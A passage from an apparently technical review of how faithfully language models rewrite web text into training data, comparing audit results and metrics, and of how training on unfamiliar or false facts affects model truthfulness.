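The most informative way to check a rewrite is to split both texts into claims and look for each claim in the other text. This gives two percentages:

supported share = source-supported claims in the rewrite / all claims in the rewrite

retained share = source claims that the rewrite keeps / all claims in the source

Unsupported additions lower only the supported share, omissions lower only the retained share, and alterations lower both. The Shazam rewrite has a supported share of 25% and a retained share of 80%, while the San Jose rewrite has 60% and about 34%, so their ranking depends on which share is used. Some audits also count contradicted source claims separately from omitted ones, because a wrong number usually does more harm than a missing one.

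Checking thousands of texts claim by claim takes a lot of work, so researchers often use quicker substitutes, such as an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) used one to test whether the source implied the rewrite, which would mean nothing had been added, and whether the rewrite implied the source, which would mean nothing had been lost. When ranking outputs to train their rewriting model, they counted a rewrite as bad if either score fell below 0.7.

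On 1,629 human-written rewrites, the two entailment scores averaged 0.94 and 0.95. The scores for particular tasks suggest that the method is coarse. When people elaborated a text to twice its length, the score for whether the source implied the longer version was still 0.92. When they cut a text by a fifth, the score was 1 in both directions. The entailment model may have missed small changes in passages of about 200 words, which seems at least as likely as people having padded and trimmed the texts without changing the content.

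Small changes are easy to find in such rewrites. In one example from Shu and colleagues, the source text mentions "the basic food groups" and gives examples from dairy, vegetables, grains, meat, and fats and sugars. A simplified version lists five groups, with fruits in place of fats and sugars. It then calls chocolate a fat and sugar food, a category missing from its list.

BERTScore measures similarity instead of implication. A language model turns every token into a vector that depends on its context, and a program matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. For source tokens x_1 to x_n and rewrite tokens y_1 to y_m, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the score F is

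R = (1/n) Σ_i max_j (x_i · y_j), P = (1/m) Σ_j max_i (x_i · y_j), F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a web page says "This tablet is not safe for children under six" and the rewrite says "This tablet is safe for children under six". If the shared words had identical vectors in both sentences and "not" resembled nothing in the rewrite, R would be 8/9, P would be 1 and F would be 0.94. Real vectors shift a little with context, but the score would stay well above 0.65, the threshold at which *RePro* accepts a rewrite as close enough in meaning. A correct paraphrase, such as "Only give this medicine to children aged six or over", shares few words with the original and could easily score lower than the dangerous rewrite that drops "not".

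A program can also compare the names of people, places and organisations in the two texts. This is quick and catches many invented details, but it would not flag the tablet sentence, which contains no names.

A model judge, which compares both texts and reports any discrepancies, should detect the missing "not", but judges disagree about what counts as a discrepancy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to retell 1,000 cases from medical exams in clinical language and at about the original length. Three model judges then checked whether each retelling added anything that could change the diagnosis or treatment. Gemini 3.8 Flash found such additions in 22.6% of the retellings, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 61.1%. Flash-Lite reported the most additions even though it had written the retellings, so bias towards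 its own text can't explain the spread.

These are also the only figures here for a 2026 commercial model rewriting a text, and even the lowest is high. Omissions and alterations seem much rarer. Three physicians read 300 retellings, a third of them in clinical language, and reported no missing or altered facts. However, they saw only retellings that had passed an automatic check, which sent back any that lost a fact.

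### What the audits found

Yue and colleagues had annotators compare 50 refined question-answer pairs with the versions extracted from the web. Refinement improved 78% of the pairs and introduced hallucinations into five (10%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate runs from about 4% to 21%. In the full dataset of 10 million pairs, that would mean between about 400,000 and 2.1 million with new hallucinations.

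Yue and colleagues describe this as a low error rate. They also mention that the refining models sometimes changed the intended meaning of the original content, and that badly formatted pairs were hard to repair. The annotators compared each pair with the extracted version, not the web page, so the 10% excludes any mistakes made during extraction.

The other audits have larger samples, but a language model or a program did most of the checking, and none of the text was for fine-tuning. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) made pretraining data with a rewriter of about 1 billion parameters. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewrote French medical web pages to pretrain encoders, models that analyse text instead of generating it. Singh and colleagues had open models rewrite patients' accounts before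 answering exam questions about them, and the rewrites were used only as test inputs.

| Audit | Rewriter | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mixtral and Qwen-72B | People | 10% of 50 pairs gained hallucinations |
| *RePro* | Small model trained for faithfulness | Automatic comparison of key points | Rewrites kept 95% of key points in 30,000 samples |
| Yu and Xiong | 1-billion model, untrained | Small fine-tuned judge | 34.8% of rewrites of 1,000 documents were faithful |
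| Yu and Xiong | Same model, trained for quality alone | Same judge | 55.0% were faithful |
| Yu and Xiong | Same model, with a faithfulness reward | Same judge | 96.1% were faithful |
| Huang and colleagues | Apparently Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | 10.4% of 501 rewrites had at least one of three kinds of error |
| Singh and colleagues | 11 open models, 3 to 24 billion parameters | A program | 5% to 39% of rewrites had an invented measurement or dose, depending on the model |

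The faithfulness rates from Yu and Xiong are for reformatting, where the rewriter turns a web document into something like a question with its answer. This is closer than plain paraphrasing to making fine-tuning data. A rewrite counted as faithful if the question was on topic and the document supported the answer. Of the untrained model's outputs, 57.0% had a wrong or unsupported answer. The other unfaithful outputs, about 8% of the total, had an off-topic question.

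The 96.1% figure needs more caution than the 34.8%. The judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a validation accuracy of 95%. If it misjudges 5% of faithful rewrites and 5% of unfaithful ones, a perfectly faithful rewriter would score 95%, so the rewriter's true error rate could be zero or a few percent. The judge also supplied the faithfulness reward during training, so the rewriter may have learned to avoid the errors this judge detects more than errors in general.

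Yu and Xiong therefore ran an independent check of how well the names in each output agreed with those in the source. Agreement was above 80% for 62% of the untrained model's outputs and 76% of the fully trained model's. This confirms that training helped, but the improvement is much smaller than a jump from 35% to 96%.

Training for quality alone made reformatted text more faithful but paraphrases less so, lowering their average BERTScore from 0.68 to 0.52. A 1-billion-parameter model probably makes many simple mistakes when it has to answer a question, and training for quality would remove some of them. There are fewer such mistakes to make in a paraphrase, and the easiest way to make one look better may be to add material.

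### Where the additions come from

Huang and colleagues told the rewriter not to invent medical facts, and they rejected documents with too little medical content before rewriting so that it wouldn't have to make facts up. The judge still flagged invented facts in 9.0% of the rewrites, altered negations in 1.6% and changed clinical relations in 3.6%. Of the 52 rewrites with at least one flag, 45 were flagged for invented facts.

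The true rate could be higher or lower than 9.0%. Huang and colleagues read every rewrite that the judge had flagged for invented facts and confirmed most of them. The rest were false alarms, such as a harmless explanation of a term in the source. They don't report checking the unflagged rewrites, where the judge may have missed some inventions. The sample also drew equally from three collections, although Wikipedia pages make up only about 0.2% of the released rewrites and ordinary web pages nearly 90%. Inventions were a recurring problem with thin or noisy sources, so the rate across the full collection may well be higher.

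Even the examples that Huang and colleagues chose to print contain added details. One web page is written in the voice of a newborn girl with a heart defect, who says that her blood flows "in all directions" in her heart and that there are tubes everywhere. The rewriter turned this into a clinical note that mentions intubation, venous lines, strict bed rest and a left-to-right shunt (blood crossing from the left side of the heart to the right). These details are plausible for such a baby, but the rewriter did not get them from the page. In the caption, Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the medical content as preserved.

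The rewriter seems to have added what a clinical note normally contains, much as Llama-2-70B-chat added what a press release normally contains. Singh and colleagues provide better evidence for this explanation because they had the same facts in several forms. Each exam case had three retellings: a clinical one, one by a patient preoccupied with money and work, and one by a patient who described the illness in terms of family and tradition. Eleven models then rewrote all three as standard clinical cases, with instructions not to "add, infer or interpret anything".

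When the source was already in clinical language, 8% of the rewrites contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the source. The figure was 29% for the accounts about money and 19% for those about family and tradition. These accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, so a shortage of text can't explain the difference. They often lacked information in the expected form. For example, a clinical case nearly always opens with the patient's age as a number, but only about half of the patients gave theirs that way. In 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts, the model stated an age that the patient hadn't given, and half of these ages were at least eight years off.

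The models also often added routine negatives, such as "no known drug allergies". Of the invented values, 12% matched the original exam question, probably because the models had seen it in training.

In a sample that a judge examined, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer to the exam question by about one percentage point. Rewriting still raised average accuracy by 2.2 points, presumably because the clinical form was easier for the models to reason about.

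Web pages vary at least as much as these accounts do. If the same pattern holds for fine-tuning data, a rewriter will probably invent more facts when it turns a personal blog into an expert answer than when it tidies an encyclopedia article, even if both pages contain the facts it needs.

### Guesses that become facts

A rewriter can also state a claim with more certainty than the source does. Huang and colleagues call this certainty inflation and found it repeatedly when they read the flagged rewrites. In one case, the rewriter reversed the meaning of a prescribing guideline.

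The second example that Huang and colleagues print shows how gradual the change can be. A woman with bronchitis asks on an essential oils website whether she can replace the black pepper oil in a blend with another oil, since she has no pain. Someone who appears to work for the seller replies that this "seems entirely conceivable to me". In the rewrite, a pharmacist's information sheet, the exchange becomes "dosage change validated" and "no pain" becomes "no chest pain", so what was apparently a seller's opinion now looks like a clinical decision. Huang and colleagues present this rewrite as adding no clinical facts, which is nearly true in a narrow sense, because the oils and the number of drops are the same.

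A similar change appears in *RePro*, whose rewriter is much more conservative. On a page about job interviews, someone answers a programming question with "i THINK" and a short calculation. The rewriter removed the "i THINK" and presented the calculation as a worked explanation. A classifier that estimates how useful a text is for pretraining ranked the original in the bottom 5% of pages and the rewrite in the top 3%. The rise was probably due to the added explanation and tidier layout, but losing the hedge evidently didn't count against the text. The answer happens to be correct. If it had been wrong and the rewriter hadn't corrected it, readers would have received the error without the hedge.

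Requests for clear, direct and expert prose make this kind of change likely, because hedges can look like clutter. In the French project, the rewriter also sometimes had to use the clipped style of clinical notes, which leaves little room for phrases like "it seems to me".

Most of the automatic measures would miss a rewrite that states a guess as fact by dropping "may". Only one word changes, so BERTScore stays high. A judge who asks whether the source supports the claim has to decide whether a guess counts as support. An entailment model should catch the change, since "coffee may cause headaches" doesn't imply "coffee causes headaches", but only if it tests whether the source implies the rewrite, because the reverse test passes. None of the audits counts certainty inflation separately, so its rate is unknown.

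### What rewriters leave out

Omissions have received less attention. Neither the flags in the French audit nor the percentages from Yue and colleagues cover them. The largest measurement is in *RePro*, which extracts the key points of a web page and checks whether the rewrite supports, omits or contradicts each one.

Its own rewriter kept 95% of the key points and omitted or contradicted the other 5%. It omitted up to 92% fewer key points than two earlier methods that rely on prompting alone: WRAP, in which a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model paraphrases a page in the style of Wikipedia, and ReWire, which uses a 70-billion-parameter rewriter. If omissions made up four of the remaining five percentage points, the worse of the two prompting methods would have left out half of the key points.

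This measure starts from the source, so it doesn't detect additions. For example, a version of the rewriter trained without any reward for faithfulness turned a page with five facts about the 1915 Gallipoli campaign into a long essay about the campaign's aims and the difficult terrain. The essay gave a starting date of May 19, which is wrong and doesn't appear on the page. The landings began on April 25, which is why ANZAC Day, one of the five facts on the page, falls on that date.

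The fully trained rewriter did much better and kept all five facts. *RePro* uses the result to show that the rewriter "strictly adheres to the original content". But the rewriter also added that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances" and changed deaths to casualties. Since military casualties normally include the wounded, this change makes the losses look much smaller than they were. A check of key points would probably count the rewrite as supported, because all the numbers match.

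Rewriters also drop more facts when the source is far from the form they have to produce. In the audited sample from Singh and colleagues, the rewrites kept 96% of the facts in the clinical retellings, 84% in the accounts about money and 81% in the accounts about family and tradition. Rewrites of the accounts in the last two groups also had the most additions.

But a rewriter can also make fewer additions by leaving out more. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without a reasoning step before the answer. A judge scored the rewrites from 0 to 5 for avoiding invented facts and for keeping the medical content. With reasoning, the first score rose from 4.44 to 4.69, but the second fell from 4.36 to 3.84, and the rewrites shrank from 72% of the source's length to 32%. Shorter rewrites have less room for invented facts, so reasoning would look like an overall improvement if only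 additions were measured.

### Do larger rewriters make fewer errors?

Huang and colleagues made that comparison as part of a larger test of 19 set-ups on the same 10,000 web pages. For each set-up, the judge, a model called Intellect-3, scored the 5,000 rewrites that contained the most medical terms. The table shows some of the results.

| Rewriter | Parameters | Avoids invented facts | Keeps medical content |
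|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 4.65 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 4.77 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | 4.77 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 4.46 | 4.43 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.73 | 4.18 |
| GPT-OSS, low reasoning | 20 billion | 3.50 | 3.55 |
| GPT-OSS, low reasoning | 120 billion | 4.25 | 4.22 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 3.66 | 3.23 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 1.88 | 1.94 |

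Larger models within the same family do better, up to a point. The larger GPT-OSS model did considerably better than the smaller one, but Qwen3.5 didn't improve beyond 27 billion parameters. A model's family and generation seem to matter more than its size. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 invented less than a Qwen3 model 26 times as large, though it dropped slightly more of the content.

Singh and colleagues found the lowest rate of invented values, 5%, in Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and the highest, 39%, in an older Ministral model with 8 billion. Size alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between two fairly small models.

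Nearly two thirds of the texts reformatted by the 1-billion-parameter model without special training were unfaithful, though that model is older as well as smaller than most in the table. Special training can apparently make up for much of this, since the most faithful rewriters in the pretraining work have between 1 and 4 billion parameters. A developer who only writes a prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues did, can't count on the same result from a small model.

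A model can score close to 5 from the judge and still make many errors. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which apparently wrote the 501 audited rewrites, scored 4.71 for avoiding invented facts, but the audit found an invented fact in about one rewrite in eleven.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest commercial models of 2026. Those models would probably make fewer mistakes when copying names and numbers, but they also contain more information that they could add.

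### Why the rates can't be averaged

It would be convenient to combine these results into a single figure of, say, 10%. But some are rates per document and others are rates per claim, which can be far apart. If a rewriter gets each claim wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the share of documents with at least one error among n claims is

1 − (1 − e)^n

With 20 claims per document, an error rate of 1% per claim would affect 18% of documents. If a rewriter keeps 95% of key points, 64% of documents with 20 key points would lose or contradict at least one. Invented facts in 9.0% of documents would correspond to only about 0.5% of claims. These conversions are rough because real errors cluster in difficult documents, but they show that preserving 95% of key points isn't necessarily better than having no errors in 90% of documents.

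The audits also count different things. Singh and colleagues' 5% to 39% covers only measurements and doses, so it would include an invented blood pressure but not a changed diagnosis. *RePro* counts missing facts but not invented ones, while the French audit does the reverse. Changing the judge can also nearly triple the rate on identical texts, as happened with the three Gemini judges.

None of the audits fully matches the rewriting of web answers for fine-tuning. The 10% figure from Yue and colleagues comes from the right kind of data, but it is based on 50 pairs, mostly in mathematics and science, where much of what the rewriter added was reasoning. The French audit has a sample ten times as large and a much newer rewriter, but that rewriter didn't have to answer a question. Yu and Xiong's reformatting task involved questions and answers, but their rewriter was much smaller than the ones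 developers have used for fine-tuning data.

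## Does the trained model become less truthful?

A training response can make a chat model less truthful in two ways. It can contain a false claim, which the model may learn and repeat. It can also contain a true claim that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Training on such a claim may teach the model to guess about other subjects when it hasn't learned the facts.

The Chicago Symphony Orchestra rewrite contains little that is false, but probably a lot that Llama-2 didn't know. It names the producer, engineers and tape editor of a concert recording from 1990. Without the page, Llama-2-70B-chat got even the year of the tour wrong, so the Llama-2 base models are unlikely to have known who edited the tape. Training on the rewrite might teach a model the editor's name, but it might also teach the model to name tape editors when asked about an orchestra's tour, whether or not it knows who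 they were.

Copying the page avoids errors that the rewriter would add, but it also keeps every obscure detail. A rewriter that drifts towards common knowledge is less faithful, but its response may better match what the trained model already knows. In the San Jose example, the rewriter dropped many of the article's figures and added general reasons why people might avoid the train, which made the response a worse account of the article but possibly a safer training example.

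How safe rewriting is depends on which model rewrites the responses and which model is trained on them. Llama-2-70B-chat has the same pretraining as Llama-2-70B, so Llama-2-70B should already have learned most of the true facts that the chat model adds. A strong commercial model of 2026 would also add facts from memory, but many of them would be new to a small open model trained on its rewrites.

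Nguyen and colleagues warned in 2024 that web text and rewriting could both harm factuality. As next steps, they proposed fact-checking the responses and finding out how much of their content the model had already learned in pretraining. They did neither themselves, and none of their tests measures truthfulness. The evidence on training on unfamiliar facts comes from other kinds of fine-tuning data.

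### Training on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

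The model learned the unknown facts slowly. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the unknown examples had done real damage. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation, where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole dataset:

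accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. The accuracy of the model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after the fiftieth pass. The model became much worse at using facts it already knew, with its accuracy falling from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions it had answered reliably before any fine-tuning.

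This damage may be small in the usual web-data pipeline, because training is short. On their largest datasets, Nguyen and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter models for slightly less than one pass through the data, and the 7-billion-parameter models for at most 2.4 passes. But large models usually need fewer passes to memorise something, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. The answers it was trained on were also just a name or a place, so it couldn't learn to pad an answer with details.

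### Learning what kind of answer to give

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a form of harm that doesn't require the model to memorise any new fact. When a model can't work out the right response to a training question, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what responses to such questions tend to look like. Its best blind guess is the distribution

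P* = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, s_i)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the training response and L is the loss. P* doesn't depend on the question. In ordinary fine-tuning, it is simply the mix of responses that the unfamiliar examples have. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a user asked about something it didn't know.

They tested the prediction on Llama-2-7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

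Kang and colleagues then took a training set of trivia questions and replaced the answers to the unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The resulting model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they instead spread the same number of "I don't know" answers at random over the training set, the model gave the reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

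In web-sourced data, the unfamiliar questions are paired with long, confident answers full of names and figures, so the model would answer other unfamiliar questions the same way. Kang and colleagues give an example from a Llama-2-7B trained on reference summaries of films and books. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, it described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy.

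A wrong answer may not reflect overconfidence inside the model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a study of invented biographies, counts a model as hallucinating about an unknown person only if its loss is higher than that of a model with no knowledge. If there are 200 equally common birthplaces, a model that gives each a probability of 1/200 has a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, and is not counted as hallucinating. A model that puts 95% on one city at random has an average loss of about 8.2 and is counted. But if both have to name a birthplace in a biography, both will nearly always name the wrong city.

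Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested more directly whether more accurate training data makes a model more truthful. They had Llama-2-7B write biographies of 500 people, either from memory or using retrieved text, and fine-tuned the same model on the results. They then had it write about 183 other people and measured the share of its claims that were correct.

| Training biographies | Accuracy of the model that wrote them | Accuracy of the trained model |
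|---|---|---|
| Written from memory | 39.1% | 37.9% |
| Written with retrieved text | 55.4% | 35.7% |

The more accurate training data produced a slightly less accurate model. With 183 people, a gap of 2.2 points could easily be chance, but the training data's 16-point advantage clearly didn't carry over to the model. The drop was larger when Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer biographies written with retrieved text to those written from memory. The model's accuracy fell to 23.5%, and its average biography had 34.9 wrong claims, up from 23.7.

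Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 answers from Open Assistant, the collection that supplied the seed pairs for instruction backtranslation. For questions that call for facts, they tested replacing the human answers with the base model's own. Wrong claims per generated biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The new model's win rate against the one trained on human answers was 51.2%, so it hadn't become less helpful. But on another set of 141 factual prompts, accuracy barely changed, from 54.4% to 54.2%.

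As a comparison, they tested Llama-2-70B-chat, the model that Nguyen and colleagues used as their rewriter. Writing from memory, it made 23.4 correct claims and 43.6 wrong ones per biography. With a web page to work from, it would have avoided many of these errors. But when the page says too little about a person, the claims this rewriter adds are more likely to be false than true.

### What newer studies confirmed and corrected

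According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta aligned Llama 3's fine-tuning examples with the model's pretraining knowledge to limit the harm from unfamiliar facts. Later research has mostly confirmed that such facts do harm, but it has revised the explanation of how they do it and what helps.

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models became less truthful as the share of unfamiliar data rose from 10% to 100%. Removing the unfamiliar knowledge made them more truthful but less helpful, because they had also learned to give in-depth answers from that material. Adding LIMA's hand-picked examples made them more helpful but less truthful. If the same holds for web-sourced responses, training on the detailed answers that help a model win on AlpacaEval may also lead it to invent details elsewhere.

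In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested which factual claims in 3,468 training pairs from Open Assistant were already known to Qwen3-4B, a small base model from 2025. For each claim in a response, another model wrote five questions, and Qwen answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. By this test, Qwen knew 79.4% of the claims. Becker and colleagues then had a model rewrite the responses without the unknown claims, or replace a response with a refusal if too little remained.

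They compared this with the approach from *FLAME* and with a version of it that kept only claims supported by Wikipedia. The table shows the results for 500 biographies. The numbers of unsupported claims can be calculated from the other figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
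| Model's own answers, as in *FLAME* | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Human answers without unfamiliar claims | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Training on the model's own answers didn't help here, unlike in the earlier experiment with Llama-2-70B. Becker and colleagues think this is because a model's own answers contain false claims. Checking them against Wikipedia did improve the result, so false claims in the training data seem to matter as well as unfamiliar ones. A web pipeline that relied on the rewriter's common knowledge to avoid unfamiliar facts would need to make sure this knowledge was correct.

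Removing unfamiliar claims had the largest effect, partly because the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies. Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts each refusal as fully correct. It rises from 34.1 to 76.4, but a user who wanted a biography would be unlikely to consider a refusal correct. The model made about half as many supported claims as before and less than a quarter as many unsupported ones. That change is worthwhile for a medical assistant but perhaps not for a trivia game. The model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing that did not call for factual accuracy.

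To isolate the cause, they varied only the share of factual claims in the training responses that were known, keeping the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. When all of these claims were known, 51.8% of the trained model's claims about people were supported. This fell to 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Training with half the claims unfamiliar was therefore about as harmful as training with all of them unfamiliar, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm grew linearly.

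The blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe could explain this. If the model already knows every claim in the ordinary responses, only the refusals involve something unfamiliar, so it learns to refuse when it doesn't know. In the other two datasets, up to 1,777 detailed answers with unfamiliar claims outnumber the refusals, and the model learns to answer anyway. The drop in refusals from 214 to 13 and then to 4 fits this explanation. If it is right, a web pipeline might do harm even if only a substantial minority of its facts were unfamiliar, though nobody has measured the share of unfamiliar facts in rewritten web responses.

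Another explanation is that new facts disturb old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the problem as a kind of forgetting. A model taught that Bergadena, an invented city with a natural-sounding name, is in Greece started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This didn't happen when the city was given a code like "Loc_fcfb42" instead, even with many new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Web pages are full of real people and places with ordinary names, so training on them would be more like the Bergadena case.

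The forgetting explanation also suggests another remedy, which is to penalise the model during training for moving too far from its earlier predictions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports that this let a model learn new facts while forgetting less. A developer who wants the model to learn facts from the web pages, as well as how to answer, would presumably prefer this to removing the facts it doesn't know.

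Later training can also change how often a model guesses. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. The share of its claims about people that were supported rose from 30.7% after fine-tuning to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning, and refusals rose from 9 to 229. So the damage from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts doesn't necessarily persist in the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues didn't put their Llama-2 models through these later stages.

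### Does rewritten web text improve truthfulness?

The closest direct test of rewritten web text concerns pretraining. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReWire, which rewrites web text with Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers pretrained models on the best tenth of their web pages, either alone or with the same amount of rewritten text, and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

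TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any false one. For MC2, a program takes a list of true and false answers to each question and computes

MC2 = Σ p(true answers) / (Σ p(true answers) + Σ p(false answers))

and then averages over the questions. The ReWire team also measured world knowledge with a group of seven other tests.

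| Training data | MC1 | MC2 | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, web text | 0.185 | 0.324 | 0.440 |
| 3 billion parameters, web and rewritten text | 0.213 | 0.355 | 0.457 |
| 7 billion parameters, web text | 0.234 | 0.361 | 0.513 |
| 7 billion parameters, web and rewritten text | 0.266 | 0.406 | 0.543 |

All six scores went up. Each MC1 gain is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two models' results as independent, but the consistent gains make it unlikely that the rewritten text seriously harmed performance on these tests. *Recycling the Web* concludes that rewriting improves truthfulness and knowledge. That is a reasonable description of the scores, but they don't show that the rewrites are accurate.

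TruthfulQA covers popular errors, such as superstitions and urban legends, and hardly any of the facts on ordinary web pages. A rewriter could get thousands of dates and job titles wrong without affecting the score. Llama-3.3 has also had chat training, which usually teaches a model to reject popular myths, so the pages it rewrites probably contain fewer myths than the web does. That alone could raise the score.

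Results from Becker and colleagues suggest that the test is a poor measure of invented facts. When they removed unfamiliar claims from the training data, the number of unsupported claims the model made about people fell by more than three quarters, but its MC2 score rose only from 54.4 to 55.5. A large increase in unsupported claims could change the score just as little.

The comparison also mixes the effect of rewriting with that of having more distinct text. In the main experiments, both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the model without rewritten text saw each page about four times, while the other saw each text about twice. The extra text could help by itself. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on twice as many good web pages for their general tests, but they don't report those models' TruthfulQA scores.

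The gains in world knowledge are small and partly reflect one test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, MMLU rose from 0.326 to 0.447, which accounts for 0.017 of the 0.030 gain in the world knowledge score if that score is a plain average of its seven tests. Guessing gives a score of about 0.25 on MMLU, so some of the improvement could come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions. The rest may well be real knowledge, but it could come from Llama-3.3 instead of the web pages.

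In one of the printed examples, the source is machine-generated gibberish that repeats the phrase "insert excel into onenote" among random words. The rewriter turned it into a guide with three numbered methods for inserting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote. Only the guide's topic comes from the page, so its accuracy depends entirely on what Llama-3.3 learned about the software in training. A faithfulness check would reject the whole guide, but a model trained on it might still learn something useful.

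The only filter after rewriting was a classifier that favours text resembling chat-model answers and popular explanations on Reddit, and it doesn't check facts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in the ReWire paper that their method could add hallucinations to the training data, and they leave filtering for truth to future work, as they did in 2024.

### The missing experiment

One could test how rewriting affects truthfulness by fine-tuning four copies of the same base model on the same instructions, each with a different set of answers. The sets would differ in their mix of false and unfamiliar claims.

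| Training answers | Likely source of false claims | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the page | The page | All those on the page |
| Faithfully rewritten | The page, plus a few copying errors | Those that survive the editing |
| Freely rewritten | The page and the rewriter | Fewer from the page, but possibly new ones from the rewriter |
| Distilled | The distilling model | Few, if it knows about as much as the trained model |

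The trained models would then write long answers to factual questions, and a checker with access to reliable sources would verify each claim. Some questions should cover subjects from the training pages, to test whether the models repeat false claims from those pages, and others should cover unrelated subjects, to test whether the models have learned to guess. The checker should count supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals separately, because a single score can rise just because a model says less.

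If false claims in the training data do the most to make the model less truthful, the faithful rewrites should do better than the distilled answers. If unfamiliar claims do more harm, the distilled answers should do better on unrelated subjects, at least when both models know about the same things. Free rewriting is the hardest to predict because it could reduce one problem while increasing the other. Repeating the experiment with a much stronger rewriter would help, because its additions would more often be true but unfamiliar.

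In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues did much of the expensive work needed to answer this question when they trained Llama-2-70B on filtered web text, rewritten responses and distilled responses. Their web set was twice as large as their distilled set, so they would have needed one more training run to compare sets of equal size. They would also have needed a less restrictive prompt for the fourth set of answers. They mainly lacked a claim-by-claim check of factual accuracy.

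The test would need more questions than most of these studies used. Suppose the share of supported claims varies between answers with a standard deviation of 25 points. With n questions for each model, the standard error of the difference between two models is 25·√(2/n) if their results are independent. With 500 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a gap like the 2.2 points in *FLAME* could be due to chance. With 2,500 questions, it falls to 0.7 points, and the same gap would be about three standard errors.

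*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes close to this design. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with 7 billion parameters on texts about people, plots and medical terms, taken either from Wikipedia or from the model itself. A program split both kinds of text into claims, and Llama-3-8B rewrote the claims as prose, so the Wikipedia version resembles a faithful rewrite and the other a distilled response. Each pair of texts had the same number of claims, to keep length from affecting the result.

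The table shows the share of supported claims in the trained models' answers about new subjects. Each cell gives the results for Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2, in that order.

| Subject | Wikipedia text | Model's own text, random claims | Model's own text, only supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54.9 / 36.2 / 32.9 | 53.4 / 43.3 / 42.2 | 69.5 / 57.8 / 60.5 |
| Plots | 34.4 / 21.4 / 25.8 | 52.1 / 34.5 / 50.5 | 67.5 / 50.9 / 59.1 |
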